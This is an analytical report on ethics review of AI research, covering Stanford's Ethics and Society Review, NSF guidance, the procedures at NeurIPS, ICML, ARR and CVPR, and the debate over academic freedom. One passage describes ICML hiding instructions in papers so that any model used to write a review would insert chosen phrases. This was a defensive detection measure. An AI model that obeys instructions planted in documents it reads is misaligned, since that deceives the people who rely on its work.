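The unanimous willingness to return is also weaker evidence of support than it seems, because about eight of the 26 respondents chose "willing, if required". Since the ESR is a condition of the grant, they may have meant only that they would still apply for the money. But all the respondents whom the panel had asked for a further reply, and who therefore had the most work, said they would take part voluntarily.

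In interviews with 16 researchers, four named concrete effects of the review, and two of them described large changes. One engineer studying well-being in buildings said the team might change its whole approach and make privacy the leading question. Six others expected the review to influence their projects but were at too early a stage to say how. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected, so even a review before funding can come too late.

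Four out of 16 is 25%, not far above the 17% of flagged ICLR papers in which Nishi and colleagues found changes to methods or procedures. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the Stanford sample includes many projects that raised no concerns and relies on what researchers reported, while Nishi and colleagues compared versions of papers that reviewers had flagged. Still, the figures offer little support for the view that early review changes far more research than late review.

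Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They questioned participants only after the review, so they had no baseline of earlier attitudes and habits. Some participants had chosen the grant programme because of the ESR, and probably viewed it more favourably than other researchers would.

The panel's written comments are firmer evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned, so a reader from another discipline evidently notices things that a project's own team misses. Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data or participants (18 projects), while panellists most often added harm to particular groups (11), such as technical barriers that keep poorer people from using a system.

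Panellists were less good at suggesting how to reduce the risks, and did so for only six projects. Bernstein and colleagues admit that academics naturally act more as reviewers than as coaches. One medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Bernstein and colleagues also left open whether another pair of panellists would have raised the same concerns. They thought the level of concern would probably be similar, but they had not run an experiment like the one at NeurIPS with two committees.

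### Should the panel be able to stop a project?

Of the 26 people surveyed, 20 agreed at least somewhat that the ESR should have the power to reject proposals, and one disagreed. In interviews, several of those who agreed wanted rejection only after repeated attempts to reach a solution, and some engineers were wary of the ESR having this power at all.

One engineer feared that funding decisions would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Another argued that ethically worrying work will happen anyway, and that worries about its outcome make it more important to investigate. A medical researcher said that an IRB is in serious trouble if it passes too many harmful experiments, but that nobody would hold the ESR accountable in the same way. The researcher therefore thought it was unclear how much authority the ESR should have.

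Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for one institute's grants but weakens as more funders adopt the process, and Bernstein and colleagues accept that they would then have to reconsider. They propose publishing the principles the panel uses, which would at least allow others to dispute them, but they have no general answer to how much mitigation is enough.

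### From one institute to a national funder

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals for more than $67 million of AI research, Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research in all fields. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%), worsening inequality (60%) and loss of privacy (45%).

Researchers on one project were developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. They proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR, which then began work on a framework for the misuse of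 AI in biomedicine. In this case the process worked as its founders hoped. But HAI gave no count of changed projects or of recommendations against funding, so the small first-year study remains the main evidence of the ESR's effects.

The ESR was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers up to $75,000 per project, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. The call for 2025 seed grants also announced an ethics and society review. In its call for letters of intent for the *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, worth up to $500,000 in the first year, HAI asks about risks but does not mention the ESR, though it set the requirements for full proposals separately.

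CASBS, the Stanford centre that administers the ESR, reported in *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022) that the founders wanted other universities and companies to copy the process, and that a foundation paid for some of the work of expanding it. The main obstacle was the panellists' time. David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of the founders, said in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could screen the proposals first, leaving professors about half of them to review.

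NSF could have taken the idea much further. Congress told the agency in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to make applicants address ethical and societal considerations where they apply. Under the resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Research ethics*, applicants can describe readily foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them, or state that none are apparent. NSF had until August 2024 to revise its instructions, but was still collecting advice that December through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*.

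HAI advised NSF to build on the statement of benefits to society that applicants already write. NSF could ask about harms in the same place, add criteria on harm to its merit review, and add one or two reviewers to existing panels, which might take less time than setting up a separate process. This is closer to the combined score that the Stanford engineer had feared than to the ESR, where the ethics panel starts work only after the merit review. It would also weaken the argument that researchers can go elsewhere, since a national funder has no obvious substitute.

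Little seems to have come of the inquiry so far. NSF deferred the edition of its proposal guide planned for fiscal year 2026. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarised a draft replacement in July 2026. The important changes it lists cover research security, publication costs and the termination of grants, but include no new requirement on harm to society. The draft had still not been finalised when *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reported on it in September.

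### The call for coordination

Conferences, journals and funders were each trying their own form of ethics review, mostly without comparing results. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022), Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues called for a joint effort. Several of them worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had urged peer reviewers in a 2021 white paper to consider accidents, unintended consequences, inappropriate applications and malicious uses. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* cited the white paper when it began asking for an ethical statement from authors whose research involves identifying people.

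Their first recommendation was to study how ethics review affects researchers' behaviour. The existing evidence, from the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements, was discouraging. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, found that most of the authors surveyed had spent less than two hours on their statements. Boyarskaya and colleagues analysed preprints and found that authors described impact mainly as a contribution to their research area and overlooked vulnerable people the work might affect. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a larger sample closely, and Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed the whole year's papers statistically. Both studies found that authors varied greatly in their engagement and preferred to discuss benefits.

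One of the Stanford engineers said that the prospect of the ESR panel had made the team sit down for two hours and think of bad ways to use its technology, and counted this as a benefit. This suggests that two hours may be enough for the exercise to be useful. The Stanford team did it before starting work, whereas Srikumar and colleagues suspected that NeurIPS authors wrote their statements towards the end of the research, which made it hard to tell whether the exercise had influenced the direction of the research.

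They proposed that organisers state the purpose of each requirement, survey authors and reviewers, and publish what they learn. As a preliminary measure of success, they suggested checking whether papers become more explicit about the downsides of the research. That is easy to count, but papers could become more explicit without researchers changing their projects.

The second recommendation was to experiment more widely. NeurIPS had ethics review, though much of its work is on methods and theory. Srikumar and colleagues found none at the leading computer vision conferences, whose research is closer to practical use. They suggested that new venues could start with a voluntary process, which would let authors get used to it and give them no reason to game it.

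The Stanford professors made the ESR compulsory because they expected a voluntary process to attract only people already interested. Most NeurIPS authors left out the discussion of societal impact once it became optional, which supports the professors' view.

Finally, Srikumar and colleagues wanted places for debate, such as annual workshops and a regular forum where conference organisers and journal editors could meet funders, social scientists and public interest advocates. Their model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists worked out norms for research on recombinant DNA. They thought written codes achieve little in a field that has not discussed and accepted the norms behind them. The disputes over copyright and public data at NeurIPS involved the same problem.

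Srikumar and colleagues recorded researchers' fears that ethics review could restrict open scientific inquiry and that researchers lacked the expertise to predict consequences. They treated these fears as another reason for the field to talk, and did not argue that the fears were mistaken. A forum might have helped with the second fear, but more information about how reviews work would not settle the first, which is partly a conflict of values.

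The field has followed only some of the recommendations. Ethics rules have spread, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference, now has its own. The regular forum apparently never came about. Research on effects has continued, most usefully in the work of Nishi and colleagues, but NeurIPS reported less than before about the outcomes of its reviews.

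## The rules at NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and CVPR by 2026

The conferences copied one another's rules even without a regular forum. ICML adapted its ethics guidelines from the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, and CVPR based its first guidelines on the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines. ACL's conferences now share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), in which authors have a paper reviewed before submitting it to a conference. ARR also took much of its author checklist from NeurIPS.

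By 2026 the four conferences used a similar basic procedure, but they differed in how organisers filtered ethics flags, what authors had to write and how much outsiders could see.

| | NeurIPS | ICML | ARR | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may flag | Technical reviewers, area chairs | Technical reviewers, area chairs | Technical reviewers, action editors (ARR's area chairs) | Technical reviewers |
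| Grounds | Possible violation of the Code of Ethics | Listed categories, or "other" | Risk of harm outside the field's norms | Significant ethical concerns |
| Who assesses the flag | Ethics reviewers | Area chair, then two ethics reviewers if needed | Ethics chairs, then ethics reviewers | Ethics committee |
| Who can reject | Program chairs | Program chairs | The conference's program chairs | Program chairs |
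| What authors must write | Checklist | Impact statement | Checklist | Account of approval or consent, if they use personal data |
| Public for accepted papers | Ordinary reviews; ethics reviews if the authors choose | Original submission and ordinary reviews | Checklist | No reviews |

Under its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors see and answer the ethics reviewers' comments, which the technical reviewers and area chair then take into account. NeurIPS (2026) described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive in its call for ethics reviewers, who each assess up to five papers. The main program committee makes all decisions and rejects papers on ethical grounds only for gross violations of the Code. The ethics review chairs said that authors in past cases received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

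The NeurIPS handbook lists harsher penalties for violating the Code than the Code's own web page, which mentions only rejection. The handbook's penalties include revoking a paper's publication and informing the home institutions of the "colluding parties". The list closely matches the handbook's penalties for collusion between authors and reviewers, so the organisers may have copied it without intending a new threat.

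### Fewer and better flags

NeurIPS relies mostly on ethics reviewers to decide which flagged papers raise ethical concerns. Its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) directed them to confirm or reject each flag, and the organisers expected some flagged papers to raise no ethical concern. Authors had to address a risk adequately but did not have to eliminate it.

ICML gives the first decision to area chairs. Its 2026 instructions ask them to choose one of four options for every paper: no action, handling the issue with the authors and technical reviewers, ethics review, or referral to the program chairs for a suspected breach of research integrity (ICML, 2026). They can dismiss a flag with only a tenuous link to the paper, such as one on a theoretical result that might have many uses. If the two ethics reviewers find a problem that the authors cannot fix, an ethics chair acts as a third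 reviewer and advises the program chairs.

This saves ethics reviewers' time, but the person who decides whether a paper needs an expert may have no expertise in ethics. However, area chairs must also confirm that papers nobody flagged raise no concerns, so they may notice problems that others missed.

ARR tries to improve how reviewers flag papers for ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reported that a "huge majority" of flags came without a proper justification, although ARR requires one. Other reviewers had flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, which is optional, or for problems with consent or copyright that they could have raised in an ordinary review. Under the guidelines, a paper does not need ethics review merely because it uses data, employs annotators or deals with medicine. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warned that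 too many flags could delay valuable research.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* ask ethics reviewers to look for a "substantial ethical issue", defined as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language processing. For each issue, the reviewer should identify the relevant part of ACL's code of ethics and suggest a remedy. Reviewers should not rely on national or regional laws, because the authors may work elsewhere. They should not demand the British minimum wage for annotators, for example, but may ask whether the authors paid a local living wage.

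ARR's process has the clearest safeguard of the four against reviewers who simply dislike a paper's politics. The safeguard is imperfect because the code has provisions as broad as "Avoid harm". A harmful practice can also pass the test if it is common enough to count as a norm.

### CVPR from 2022 to 2026

CVPR (2022) said in its guidelines that it was formally addressing ethical questions for the first time. The guidelines mainly encouraged authors to discuss possible harms, but technical reviewers could also flag glaring violations. An ombudsperson examined the flags, and the program chairs could reject a paper in rare cases. This process was much smaller than NeurIPS's. Srikumar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the leading computer vision conferences had no ethics review, possibly because they did their research before CVPR's process began.

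An ethics committee had replaced the ombudsperson at CVPR by 2024, and probably by 2023. ICCV, a sister conference, already had such a committee under its *Ethics Guidelines* (2023), and CVPR (2024) used the same wording in guidelines adapted from its 2023 version.

According to the author guidelines of CVPR (2026), the committee still existed in 2026. In its instructions for reviewers, CVPR (2026) wrote that it wanted to raise awareness of harm to society without a formal policy "(yet)". Reviewers should not reject a paper merely for omitting the subject, but they should report glaring violations to the area chairs and program chairs. The passages on this do not mention the committee, and the guide for area chairs from CVPR (2026) does not include a step for handling ethics flags. The people who would have to start the committee's process therefore receive little guidance on using it.

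### What authors must write

ICML requires an impact statement like the one NeurIPS made optional in 2021. But in its call for papers, ICML (2026) offers stock text for ordinary cases, in which authors say that none of the potential consequences of their work needs highlighting. ICML warns that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone later flags the paper. Most NeurIPS authors dropped the discussion once it became optional, so many ICML authors probably use the stock text, and for them the requirement achieves little.

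ICML has also relaxed what it expects of authors whose work carries risks. The 2024 version of its *Publication Ethics* required them to explain their decisions and possible ways to reduce the risks. Papers directly connected to human rights, such as work on weapons, were to include reasonable recommendations for reducing risks. In 2026, ICML's *Research Ethics* only "strongly encouraged" authors to propose such measures where feasible, and a paper on weapons "may" suggest some where appropriate. ICML also added that authors need not fully cover risks from general-purpose methods that others apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways".

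The new allowance answers the fair complaint that even specialists cannot foresee every use of a general technique. But CVPR points out in its author guidelines that most papers in its field are about general-purpose methods, and that effects on society often come from the combined progress of many papers. If each team may leave out distant uses, nobody has to consider these combined effects.

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review (ARR) rely on checklists. ARR accepts "no" if the authors justify it, but rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to give details. Starting with EMNLP 2025, conferences have published the completed checklists of accepted papers. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, ACL Rolling Review (2025) warned that incorrect or misleading answers could also lead to rejection without review, and said it hoped authors would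 think more carefully if they knew others would read their answers.

### A scraped face dataset under the four sets of rules

Suppose a team downloads photographs of 50,000 people, with names and captions, from public web pages without asking permission. The team trains a face-recognition system on the photographs and wants to publish the dataset.

At NeurIPS, the Code would require the team to ask for consent or explain why it could not, and to limit identifying information unless people had agreed to its use. Someone would probably flag the paper for privacy. The ethics reviewers might then suggest removing the names, or sharing the data only with researchers who agree to certain terms. If the team had a reasonable explanation and made such changes, the program chairs could still accept the paper, because the Code does not strictly require consent.

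ICML's allowance for speculative uses would not help the team, since recognising faces is the purpose of the work. The work might also breach the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. ICML's list of practices banned by the Act includes building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet. However, the ban might not apply to the team. ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the Act "where applicable", and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, an exemption that ICML's summary leaves out. An area chair unsure of the law would have good reason to ask for ethics review.

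At ARR, which might receive the paper because of the captions, an ethics reviewer should not rely on the AI Act, because it is regional law. The team would have to address the websites' terms of service, consent, identifying information and approval by an ethics board in the checklist. Missing consent would not by itself justify ethics review, but publishing faces with names might well go beyond the field's norms. The reviewing guidelines include a similar example, in which researchers deceive a website's moderators, scrape private posts and release them with usernames. Even in that case, the sample review only asks the researchers to document any permission they had and explain how they will remove personal information.

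CVPR would expect the team to report IRB approval, or to explain how it obtained the photographs and whether anyone consented. Reviewers should alert the chairs if the paper included neither. But once the dataset was public, other researchers could use it without discussing consent, and reviewers should not penalise them for this. If its creators later withdrew it, as happened with the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, CVPR would advise authors against using it and forbid reviewers to demand comparisons on it. ECCV (2026), another vision conference, has nearly the same guidelines but adds its publisher's rule that studies of human participants must include statements on ethics approval and informed consent.

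All four conferences would most likely request changes. The team would face its hardest legal questions at ICML, and could avoid them by submitting the paper elsewhere.

### Ethics in the ordinary score

In 2020, NeurIPS told technical reviewers not to let an ethics flag affect a paper's score. By 2026, its review form listed "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason for the lowest score, as did the form in the reviewer instructions of ICML (2026). Reviewers at both conferences may give the two highest scores only to papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

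A technical reviewer can therefore mark a paper down on ethical grounds without flagging it. No ethics reviewer would then check the judgement, and counts of ethics rejections would omit any rejection that resulted. For anyone who shares Domingos's fear of political bias, this is more worrying than ethics review itself. Both conferences do tell reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms, but that instruction does not protect authors who dispute that a risk exists.

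Outsiders would also find it hard to detect bias among the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it publishes an ethics review only if an accepted paper's authors choose to release it. This spares authors embarrassment, but a study like that of Liu and colleagues would now have to rely on the reviews authors chose to release. In 2026 ICML began publishing each accepted paper's original submission alongside the final version, so researchers can at least see what authors changed, but its list of published material does not mention ethics reviews.

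### The missing figures

There appears to be no public count of ethics flags or ethical rejections at any of the four conferences for 2024 to 2026, and no public record naming a paper rejected on ethical grounds. The NeurIPS ethics review chairs confirmed that such rejections had occurred, but did not say how many or when.

The closest comparison is FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 of 812 submissions in 2025, or 5.5%, according to the program chairs' post for FAccT (2025). That is higher than the 3.77% at NeurIPS in 2023, although many FAccT authors study ethics themselves. The most common reason was that a study of human subjects did not mention review by an ethics committee. This omission does not mean the research was improper, and authors cleared up some cases in their replies. The chairs recommended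 that reviewers raise such concerns directly in their reviews, much as ARR advises. FAccT (2026) kept a box for flags, and the program chairs check each one before bringing in further reviewers.

ICML requires most submissions to have an author who reviews other papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, because these reviewers had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, after agreeing not to. ICML caught them by hiding instructions in the papers they reviewed that led a model to include two chosen phrases in its review. Such misconduct falls under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a separate policy from its rules on research, so the rejections did not concern the ethics of the rejected papers. ACL (2026) similarly rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted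 because they cited literature that does not exist, which is a matter of research integrity.

### The argument over academic freedom

Emily Bender, one of NAACL's ethics chairs in 2021, returned to the charge of censorship in a 2024 talk, *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*. She discussed a 2019 EMNLP paper on predicting prison terms from the accusations of Chinese prosecutors. The system was meant as an independent check when courts review judgements. Leins and colleagues objected in 2020 that it was debatable whether algorithms should be used at all in decisions about human freedom. In 2021, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that academic freedom must count in deciding whether such research is acceptable, and warned of a "threat of moralism" in the field. Because researchers around the world hold different values, they wanted the field to default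 to the most permissive position.

In reply to the charge of censorship, Bender argued that publication venues exist to judge academic quality, that academic freedom brings responsibility for academic integrity, and that ethical practice and scientific validity are "almost never at odds". The last point is plausible for many data problems, since a carelessly collected dataset is often a poor one. But it does not apply to the prison-term paper, because the objection to that paper would remain even if every prediction were accurate. Critics of ethics review worry mainly about such cases, however rare they are.

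The permissive default has its own weakness, because it considers the differences among researchers but gives the defendants no say. ARR's rules are a compromise. They favour authors by requiring ethics reviewers to show a risk beyond the field's norms, but reviewers can still object to a use of the technology. One of ARR's model reviews criticises a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation, and concludes that the most the authors can do is promise not to release it.

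Ethics review may also do too little. ACL says on its ethics site that it is "sorely lacking" the people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like. ARR's campaign against mistaken flags is reasonable, but this shortage gives organisers another reason to send fewer papers to ethics review, whether or not the papers need it.
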